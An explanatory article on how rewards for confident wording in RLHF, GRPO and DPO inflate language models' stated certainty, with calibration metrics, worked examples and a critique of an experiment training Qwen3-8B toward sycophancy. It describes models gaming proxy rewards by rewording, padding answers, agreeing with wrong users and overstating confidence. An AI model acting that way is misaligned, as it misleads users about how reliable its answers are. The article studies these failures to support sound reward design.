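# Rewarding confident wording in language models: how it inflates stated certainty and harms calibration

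## Stated confidence, calibration and training by reward

A large language model's wording often signals how much a reader can rely on its answer. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, a model might write "It definitely opened in 1869" or "It probably opened in 1869". Both answers give the same date, but a reader has more reason to check the second if anything depends on it.

Developers influence how confident a model sounds when they train it with a reward, a score used to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some rewards favor confident wording, either openly, by giving points for words such as "definitely", or indirectly, because the people or programs that score the answers mark down expressions of doubt. Training can then make a model sound more certain while it is wrong as often as before. Confidence inflation is a rise in stated confidence without a matching rise in accuracy.

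### What the words convey

A certainty word is a word or phrase that signals sureness, such as "definitely". It is called a "strengthener" or "booster" in some papers. A hedge, also called a "weakener", signals doubt, as "probably" does.

Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on words like "definitely" and "probably" since the 1960s. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles and found that people read "definite" as a probability of about 95% on average. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several sources into a table that puts "definite" at 0.99, "probable" at 0.68 and "likely" at 0.66. Both works list the adjectives, but the adverbs presumably have similar values. On those figures, a reader should expect at most about five errors in a hundred answers that say "definitely"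 and around thirty in a hundred that say "probably".

These are averages, and individual readings vary. In one study that Vogel and colleagues cite, readings of "likely" ran from 0.5 to 0.95. Language models mostly reproduce the average human reading. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on eleven expressions. The models kept the human order and differed most from people on "possible" (about 51, against a human 37). However, models can read a word as people do without using it that way. When Duan and colleagues fitted a value to each word from how often models were right when they used it, the values differed substantially from the human table.

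### Stated and internal confidence

Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, in words or as a number such as "80%". Many papers write "verbalized confidence" for the same thing. Internal confidence is the probability that the model's own output distribution gives to its answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its tokens:

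$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives long answers small values, so researchers often adjust for length. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), for instance, uses the mean probability of the tokens in the answer. Multiple-choice questions are simpler because researchers can use the probability of the chosen option directly.

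Stated confidence can change while internal confidence does not, because the word "definitely" is a token with its own probability. Suppose a model gives 1869 a probability of 0.6 and 1859 a probability of 0.3, and puts "definitely" in a fifth of its answers. Training might raise that fifth to nine tenths without changing the probabilities of the two dates. The model would then sound much surer but still give 1859, the wrong year, three times in ten. Training can also sharpen the probabilities of the dates without changing the wording around them.

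Evidence from inside models also suggests that stated confidence is largely separate from accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted linear predictors to the internal activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model answers correctly and the other predicted the confidence it states. Their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding a multiple of the stated-confidence direction while Mistral-7B wrote raised its mean stated confidence on mathematics questions from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the figure to 23.1%. In those runs the model only rated its confidence. When it had to solve the problem and rate itself in one answer, stronger steering also lowered its accuracy, so the separation is not complete.

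A model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Putting criticism or approval before the question could raise a model's stated confidence, but did not bring it closer to the internal probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

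A model's internal confidence is also an imperfect standard, because its output probabilities are often too high or too low, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Whether to trust a given level of confidence depends on how often the answers given with it are right.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

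$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

No single answer can show this, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. One needs many answers, sorted into groups of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

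$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group and $n$ is the total number of answers. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group. This measure matters when even one badly calibrated range of confidence would do harm.

As an example, take 100 invented answers in three groups, with round numbers near the human readings of the words.

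| Wording | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "definitely" | 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| "probably" | 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "perhaps" | 0.50 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.11, and the maximum calibration error is 0.20. The model is overconfident when it writes "definitely" and slightly underconfident when it writes "perhaps", and ECE counts both as error.

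A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table is right 67 times in 100. If it attached a confidence of 0.67 to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a reader couldn't use the confidence to decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes this weakness. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

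The table gives 67 × 33 = 2,211 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 924 pairs and the same confidence in 763. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (924 + 381.5) / 2,211, or about 0.59. This is weak compared with values in the literature for realistic factual questions, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

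Confidence inflation can affect ECE and AUROC differently. If training adds 0.05 to every confidence in the table and changes no answer, ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.14, but AUROC stays at 0.59 because the order of the answers is the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the general point that AUROC cannot detect a uniform rise. If training instead puts "definitely" in every answer, ECE rises to 0.28 and AUROC falls to 0.5. Anyone judging a reward for confident wording therefore needs both measures, along with the mean stated confidence and the accuracy.

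Accuracy matters here because ECE can fall when nothing about the model's confidence has improved. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy $a$ is no higher than $q$, then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a.$$

If "definitely" is scored as 0.95 confidence, a model that writes it every time and is right 67% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.28. If further training raises its accuracy to 80%, its ECE drops to 0.15, although its wording has not changed. A developer could easily mistake that drop for better calibration. The effect is also strong in real models. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and raw calibration error in their comparisons of model pairs.

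One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. The same method works for comparing one model before and after training. The questions it got wrong both times are the most informative, because any increase in stated confidence on them is attached to answers that are still wrong.

### How a reward changes a model

In each round of training by reward, the model writes several answers to a prompt, sampling each token from its output probabilities. A scorer gives each answer a number. An update then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in higher-scored answers more likely and those in lower-scored answers less likely. Over many rounds, the model writes more of whatever the scorer rewarded, including any wording that happened to accompany high scores.

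Where answers have a known solution, the scorer can be a program that checks it. Elsewhere developers commonly use a reward model, a model that learns from human or AI preferences to score answers. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual training loss,

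$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. Truth enters only so far as raters preferred true answers, and reward models can pick up a liking for high stated confidence along the way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using such scores as the reward. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward for a prompt and makes an answer more likely if its reward is higher than the estimate. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model.

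Most such training also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from how it was before that training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A coefficient, usually written β, sets the penalty's weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF developers traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward. The penalty applies to all drift alike, whether in what the model claims or in how confidently it claims it.

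GRPO (group relative policy optimization) dispenses with PPO's separate estimate of the expected reward. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 thus become +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all the answers earn the same reward, they provide no training signal, a limitation *RePO* (2025) sets out to address. *FIPO* (2026) notes that GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit, regardless of its contribution. When "It definitely opened in 1869" scores well, the update favours "definitely" as well as "1869".

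Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of chosen and rejected pairs but needs no separate reward model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, with a comparison to the original model included in the formula. Raters who dislike hedging can therefore influence a DPO model just as they can influence a reward model.

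### Why confidence is a tempting stand-in for correctness

A developer who wants correct answers but cannot check them may treat confident wording as a sign of correctness. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express uncertainty in their answers and scored the wording with the human table. The scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance.

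Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that under a plain prompt, most models' wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Telling models to hedge when uncertain helped a good deal in some cases. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53.

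Scoring wording also takes very little time and money. Tao and colleagues built a small model that turns hedged sentences into confidence scores, and it processed a SimpleQA evaluation in 1.32 seconds at almost no cost. An earlier method that used GPT-5 as the judge took over ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Checking whether the answers are true requires a reference answer, a test or an expert. For open-ended writing, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider even the definition of correctness an open problem.

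The correlation between confident wording and correctness depends on how the model used that wording before it was rewarded. "Definitely" is informative only while the model writes it more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Rewarding the word reinforces it in wrong answers too, and once it appears in every answer, its AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.5, whatever it was before.

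## Working out what a reward for confident wording pays for

A developer can find out which wording a reward favors before training a model. They can write an answer's expected reward as a function of its stated confidence, then find the confidence level that maximizes it. Training pushes the model towards that level. If "definitely" has the highest expected reward even when the answer is probably wrong, the reward will tend to inflate confidence.

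### The expected-reward check

Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right and $c$ the confidence the model states, both between 0 and 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, write $f(c)$ for the reward a right answer earns at that confidence and $g(c)$ for the reward a wrong one earns. The expected reward is then

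$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

The check is to hold $p$ fixed and find the $c$ that makes $E$ largest. $p$ can be held fixed because changing "probably" to "definitely" doesn't change the date in the answer. If a reward favors honest confidence, $E$ is largest at $c = p$ for every $p$. When the model uses words instead of numbers, $c$ can be the probability readers attach to the word, or 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged wording.

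Here is the check for four simple rewards, each of which gives 1 for a correct answer. The developer sets the positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$.

| Case | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Expected reward | Best stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence bonus | $1 + bc$ | $bc$ | $p + bc$ | 1, whatever $p$ is |
| 2. Hedging bonus | $1 + b(1-c)$ | $b(1-c)$ | $p + b(1-c)$ | 0, whatever $p$ is |
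| 3. Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | $p$ | any |
| 4. Bonus and penalty | $1 + ac$ | $-dc$ | $p + c\,[ap - d(1-p)]$ | 1 if $p > d/(a+d)$, 0 if $p$ is lower |

None of the four has its maximum at $c = p$.

### Bonuses that ignore correctness

With a confidence bonus, each extra unit of stated confidence earns $b$ whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, $b$ is 0.2, and the model has a 30% chance of being right. Truthfully stating 0.3 earns 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.36 on average, and stating 0.9 earns 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48. Raising stated confidence from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore adds 0.12 points, and it would add the same amount for a model with a 10% chance of being right.

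In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) ran an experiment meant to damage calibration. It included a bonus of up to 0.5 points for high-certainty words, whether or not the answer was correct.

A confidence bonus can also be less obvious. *ConfClip* (2025) multiplies the correctness reward by the model's internal confidence in its response. Whether this is safer than adding the two depends on the reward for a wrong answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right and $c$ the model's confidence. If the reward for a wrong answer is 0, the expected reward is $pc$, which is highest at full confidence for any $p$ above zero, because confidence doesn't change the reward for a wrong answer. If the reward for a wrong answer is −1, the expected reward is $c(2p - 1)$, which rises with confidence only when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

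A hedging bonus has the opposite fault, because it rewards a model for hedging even on facts it knows well. With $b$ at 0.2, a model that is 95% sure gets an average reward of 0.96 by stating 0.95 and 1.15 by stating 0. Once every answer carries the same hedge, readers can't use it to tell which answers are less reliable.

### Paying for correctness alone

A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the stated confidence $c$, so it gives a model that was overconfident before training no reason to change. The model's wording can also drift along with the answers that training reinforces, and only the KL penalty restrains that drift.

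*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that a reward for correctness alone can encourage guessing, since a wrong guess scores the same as admitting ignorance. It reports that this reward often worsens calibration and produces more false answers in subjects outside the training data. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems under several different rewards and asked it for a numerical confidence with each answer. The model was most overconfident when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

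The reward is flat only with respect to stated confidence. *SanSi* (2026) explains that, for questions with fixed options, the expected reward under this scheme is the probability the model gives to the correct option. It is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option. Training for correctness therefore pushes internal confidence up.

### A bonus for confident right answers and a penalty for confident wrong ones

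The fourth reward makes confidence risky. A confident answer earns $a$ more than a hedged one if it is right and loses $d$ if it is wrong. The points for correctness are the same either way and drop out of the comparison. Confident wording pays when

$$ap - d(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{d}{a+d}.$$

If $a$ and $d$ are both 0.2, the threshold is 50%. Raising $d$ to 0.6 moves it to 75%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $a$, so doubling both doesn't change it.

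Most published rules of this kind let the model decline to answer instead of hedging, but the arithmetic is the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model a threshold $t$ and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. With $a = 1$ and $d = t/(1-t)$, the formula gives $t$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses different point values. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

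Rewarding "I don't know" also raises the threshold. In one prompt from *I-CALM* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Compared with declining, answering gains 0.6 if right and loses 1.4 if wrong, so $a$ is 0.6, $d$ is 1.4 and the threshold is 70%. Without the 0.4, it would be 50%. A rule can also set a threshold without penalties, as in a prompt from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for "I don't know".

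| Rule | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, $t$ = 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 85% |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% |
| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, unpenalized prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |

These numbers are easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that an earlier preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, although the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

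The points for correctness should stay in the reward even though they cancel in the formula. Without them, a hedged answer earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. A model whose confidence is below the threshold would then gain nothing by looking for the right answer.

### Why the result is a threshold and not a scale

With a bonus and a penalty, the expected reward is a straight line in $c$. It is highest at $c = 1$ if the line slopes up and at $c = 0$ if it slopes down, so no value in between is ever best. With a threshold of 75%, the best confidence is 1 whether an answer has a 76% or a 99% chance of being right, and 0 whether it has a 74% or a 10% chance.

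*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) describes a reward of this shape as "confidence-calibrated". The reward converts the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, into a confidence score between 0 and 1. A right answer earns $\alpha$ times the score, and a wrong one loses $\beta$ times the score. If the probability $p$ of being right stays fixed, the model maximizes its expected reward with the highest possible score when $p$ exceeds $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and with the lowest possible score otherwise. Such a reward can discourage confident errors, but it gives the model no reason to distinguish 80% confidence from 95% when both are above that threshold.

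More levels of confidence give more thresholds. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests a marking scheme with three levels:

| Stated level | Right | Wrong | Expected marks | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | $p$ | $p$ is below 67% |
| Middle | +2 | −2 | $4p - 2$ | $p$ is from 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | $9p - 6$ | $p$ is above 80% |

A developer could tie three phrases to these levels in the same way. The reward has to be a curved function of $c$, as in proper scoring rules, to make every value of $c$ the best one for its own $p$.

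A single threshold can still be useful if it suits the word. Readers take "definitely" to mean about 95% certain. For the word to raise the model's expected reward only above that level, the penalty for a wrong "definitely" must be 19 times the reward for a right one. A lower threshold may be enough in practice, because the average accuracy of answers above a threshold is higher than the threshold itself. How much higher depends on how many easy questions the model gets.

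In a small experiment, training turned graded doubt into this kind of two-way decision. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models of about 10 million parameters on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works but has sometimes permanently stopped working. When the tool failed, the model could try it again or switch to another. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probability of switching closely followed the true probability that the tool no longer worked. The researchers then rewarded only success, which made switching the better choice once that true probability passed about 44%. For tools that rarely stopped working, the model's probability of switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. The model made better choices, but its probability of switching no longer matched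 the probability that the tool had stopped working. The experiment measured probabilities of actions, not stated confidence, but the cause is the same, a reward for being on the right side of a threshold.

### When training misses the computed threshold

The check identifies the best wording for a model that knows its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* states that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model has this knowledge. A model that mistakes a 50% chance for an 80% chance will write "definitely" too often, even if the penalty is perfectly chosen.

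The training algorithm can also remove the information that sets the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When a group contains only two different rewards, the normalized rewards depend on how many answers got each one, not on the size of the gap between them. For example, with $a$ at 0.2, a group of two confident right answers and two confident wrong ones gets rewards of 1.2, 1.2, −0.2 and −0.2 if $d$ is 0.2, and 1.2, 1.2, −0.6 and −0.6 if $d$ is 0.6. GRPO turns both sets into +1, +1, −1 and −1, so tripling the penalty has no effect.

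This division can shift the threshold. Suppose each group of answers to a question is either all right or all wrong, the model cannot tell which, and the same share of answers is confident in both cases. Confident answers score $a$ more than hedged ones in an all-right group and $d$ less in an all-wrong group. The division makes these two gaps the same size, so training favours confidence overall whenever more than half the groups are right. The threshold is then 50%, whatever values of $a$ and $d$ the developer chose.

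He and colleagues found the problem in a method that states a target accuracy in the prompt and sets the penalty to match. Models trained with it declined to answer about equally often at every target. The researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation and rescaled the rewards to keep large penalties from destabilizing training. After these changes, as the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

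Reward models trained on rankings have a related weakness. In a 2023 talk on truthfulness, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that reinforcement learning could teach a model when to express uncertainty. But The Decoder reported that the reward model OpenAI used at the time predicted which of two answers was better and gave no effective signal of how much better. The threshold depends on the size of that difference because it is set by the loss from a confident error relative to the gain from a confident right answer.

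### Why the correlation breaks under selection

A developer might accept that a confidence bonus ignores correctness and still use one, because confident answers really are right more often. Take 100 answers to 100 different questions:

| Wording | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Hedged | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |

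If readers take the confident wording to mean 90% and the hedged wording to mean 50%, this model is perfectly calibrated. Someone who keeps only the confident answers gets 90% accuracy.

That figure describes answers the model wrote before anyone selected for confidence. Suppose the developer samples several answers to each question and keeps a confident one if there is one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume the model always gives the same answer to a question and varies only the wording. Its wording is confident in 18 of 58 samples on the questions it gets right and in 2 of 42 on the questions it gets wrong.

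| Samples per question | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 49 | 9 | 84% |
| 20 | 58 | 26 | 69% |
| 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |

With enough samples, even a wrong answer appears in a confident version, and selecting for confident wording picks that version. This doesn't change the model's knowledge, but its confident wording no longer indicates whether an answer is likely to be right.

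The same thing happens with other proxies for quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when an imperfect reward model is used to choose the best of many samples, the true quality of the chosen answer can eventually fall as the number of samples grows. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described a proxy objective as a "locally-valid approximation" of the real one. The 90% in the example is locally valid in that it describes the model at the time of the count.

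Training selects more strongly than this because each round starts from a model that the last round made more confident. It also favors the change that is easiest to find. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, they all score 0 for correctness. Their rewards then differ only by the bonus, so the update can only teach wording. The model would have to produce the right answer at least once to learn it.

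A model is much more likely to produce confident wording by chance than a rare right answer. If 2 in 42 wrong answers are confident, a group of eight wrong answers has about a 32% chance of containing at least one confident version. If the model produces the right answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how much this matters in their puzzles. A run had even odds of learning a rare winning action if about 35 groups were expected to contain a success with it. When the action appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the model's original training data, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when they ran four to eight times longer, so the obstacle was too few successes. Successes with "definitely" are far more common, because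 the word gets the bonus in any answer.

### When rewarding confidence could improve accuracy

There is a serious case for rewarding confidence when correct answers are unavailable. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (2025) calls this a natural alternative because confidence correlates with correctness, and reports that earlier methods of this kind brought notable gains in reasoning.

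Those methods reward internal confidence, which can change the answers. Suppose a model gives the right year for the Suez Canal 60% of the time. Training that concentrates probability on its most likely answer could bring that close to 100%. If its most likely answer is a wrong year, the same training removes any chance of the right one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore gives two conditions for rewarding low entropy: the model must already put useful probability on good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. The survey attributes the reported gains to abilities the model already had.

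Even then the gains may not last. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards computed from the model's own confidence eventually collapse regardless of how training is tuned. Some methods degraded slowly, while others led the model to write very short answers or pad its answers with repeated text, because either can raise a confidence score without improving the reasoning.

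Besides those two conditions, rewarding confident wording requires that the wording distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, because GRPO compares answers only within a question. In the 100-answer example, the confident answers may be the ones to easy questions. Confidence would then correlate with correctness across the 100 answers but wouldn't help training choose between two answers to a hard question.

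A bonus for confident wording can improve accuracy for a while if the model words its right answers more confidently than its wrong answers to the same question. Suppose the right answer is 1869, and the model writes 1869 in 60% of its answers and 1859 in 30%. It adds "definitely" to 30% of its 1869 answers and 5% of its 1859 answers. Answers of 1869 then receive the bonus twelve times as often as answers of 1859, although they are only twice as common, so early updates favor the right year. This advantage shrinks as the model adds "definitely" to more answers of both kinds, and it disappears once the model always adds the word to both. Accuracy would keep improving only if something stopped the model from adding "definitely" to wrong answers, and the bonus rewards the model for adding it.

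Adding a reward for correctness can improve the model's answers, but it doesn't stop the model from wording them too confidently. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) adds one to keep the model from getting the confidence reward by repeating the same wrong answer. With a plain confidence bonus, the expected reward already includes $p$ for correctness but is still highest when stated confidence is at its maximum, $c = 1$.

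A developer who wants to try a bonus anyway can test the main condition on a few hundred questions with known answers. The test is to sample a dozen or more answers to each question and check whether the confident ones are more accurate than the hedged ones. If they are equally accurate within questions, the bonus will not improve accuracy. If the confident ones are more accurate, the developer needs to repeat the comparison during training, because the bonus itself gradually removes the difference.

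## Testing a reward for certainty words on Qwen3-8B

The expected-reward check predicts that a bonus for certainty words will inflate stated confidence. Sahoo's April 2026 experiment included such a bonus but did not test this prediction, because it measured internal confidence instead of stated confidence. It also did not establish any harm to calibration.

Sahoo mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong, and added a smaller bonus for certainty words to a reward for agreeing. *Towards Trustworthy Predictions*, a 2026 calibration workshop at the statistics and machine-learning conference AISTATS, accepted the paper. Sahoo defines the rewards in an appendix. The workshop limited papers to four pages and warned that reviewers might not read appendices carefully.

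### The three models

Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

The base model was Qwen3-8B with no further training. Sahoo describes it as raw pretrained weights, but Qwen's model card also lists post-training, so the model had already learned to follow instructions and human preferences.

To make the neutral model, Sahoo fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, each paired with its correct short answer. This model controls for the effect of further training on trivia.

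The GRPO model trained on the same 3,000 questions for 750 steps. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer, which Sahoo took from another question in the set, and invited the model to agree. For example, a prompt about the painter of *The Dance Class* suggested "Keanu Reaves". The model wrote four answers to each prompt, of up to 64 tokens each. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.1. Yamani's *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath* gives 0.04 for the original GRPO work.

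### What the two rewards paid for

The main reward depends on which words appear in the answer:

- An answer earns +1 if it contains the planted wrong answer or one of nine agreement terms, such as "yes" or "correct", and no disagreement term.
- It earns −1 if it contains a disagreement term, such as "wrong", "actually" or "no" followed by a comma.
- Any other answer earns +0.2.

The auxiliary reward is the share of 11 certainty terms that appear in the answer, up to a cap of 0.5:

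$$r_{\text{conf}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of listed terms that appear}}{11},\ 0.5\right)$$

The terms are "certainly", "definitely", "absolutely", "of course", "yes", "correct", "right", "exactly", "indeed", "sure" and "no doubt". Each adds about 0.09 to the reward, and repeats add nothing. Five terms add 0.45, so the cap takes effect only at the sixth. Few natural answers of 64 tokens would contain six different terms, so the cap probably made little difference.

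Applying both formulas to some invented replies about the painter, who was Edgar Degas, gives these rewards:

| Reply | Main reward | Word reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, absolutely." | +1 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| "The correct answer is Edgar Degas." | +1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| "It was definitely Edgar Degas." | +0.2 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| "It was probably Edgar Degas." | +0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "No, it was definitely Edgar Degas." | −1 | 0.09 | −0.91 |
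| "No, it was Edgar Degas." | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |

Five of the six replies name the right painter, yet their rewards range from −1 to 1.09. A model could therefore raise its reward substantially by rewording its corrections, without agreeing more often.

Sahoo's example has the same problem. When the prompt suggested Keanu Reaves, the model before training replied that Keanu Reeves is an actor and that there seemed to be a mistake. Sahoo counts this as a correction worth −1. But the words Sahoo quotes contain no term from the disagreement list, which has "mistaken" but not "mistake", so the formula gives them +0.2. If the model had copied the misspelled name from the prompt, the formula would have given +1.

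The formula also doesn't specify how the program finds a term. If the program splits the answer into single words, "of course" and "no doubt" can never match. If it searches for strings of letters, "sure" also matches "measure" and "right" matches "bright". Anyone reusing the reward should first test the matching code on a few sentences containing words and phrases like these.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the small word reward can have a large influence. If all four answers to a prompt contradict the user and only one contains "definitely", its 0.09 bonus has as much effect as the 2-point difference between one agreeing answer and three contradicting ones. Such ties in the main reward may have been common early in training, since the model tended to contradict the user.

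### No established effect on calibration

Sahoo tested all three models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, covering high school mathematics, biology, physics, world history and moral scenarios. Sahoo took the probabilities each model gave to the letters A to D without having it write an answer, rescaled them to sum to 1, and used the largest as the model's confidence.

| Model | ECE | 95% interval for ECE | Maximum calibration error | Accuracy |
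|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Neutral | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| GRPO | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 0.223 | 54.9% |

The GRPO model's ECE was 0.006 higher than the base model's (p = 0.38) and about 0.005 higher than the neutral model's (p = 0.41). If training had no effect on ECE, differences at least this large would occur about 40% of the time. Sahoo acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant but calls it a consistent "directional" degradation.

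Even the direction of the difference in calibration is doubtful. The GRPO model was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the base model. In an overconfident model, that drop can raise ECE by 0.007 with no change in confidence, which is enough to account for the whole difference in ECE. The maximum calibration error depends on a single group of about 91 questions. When Sahoo recalculated it on 800 of the 1,000 questions, the order reversed, and the base model had the larger error (0.279 against 0.254).

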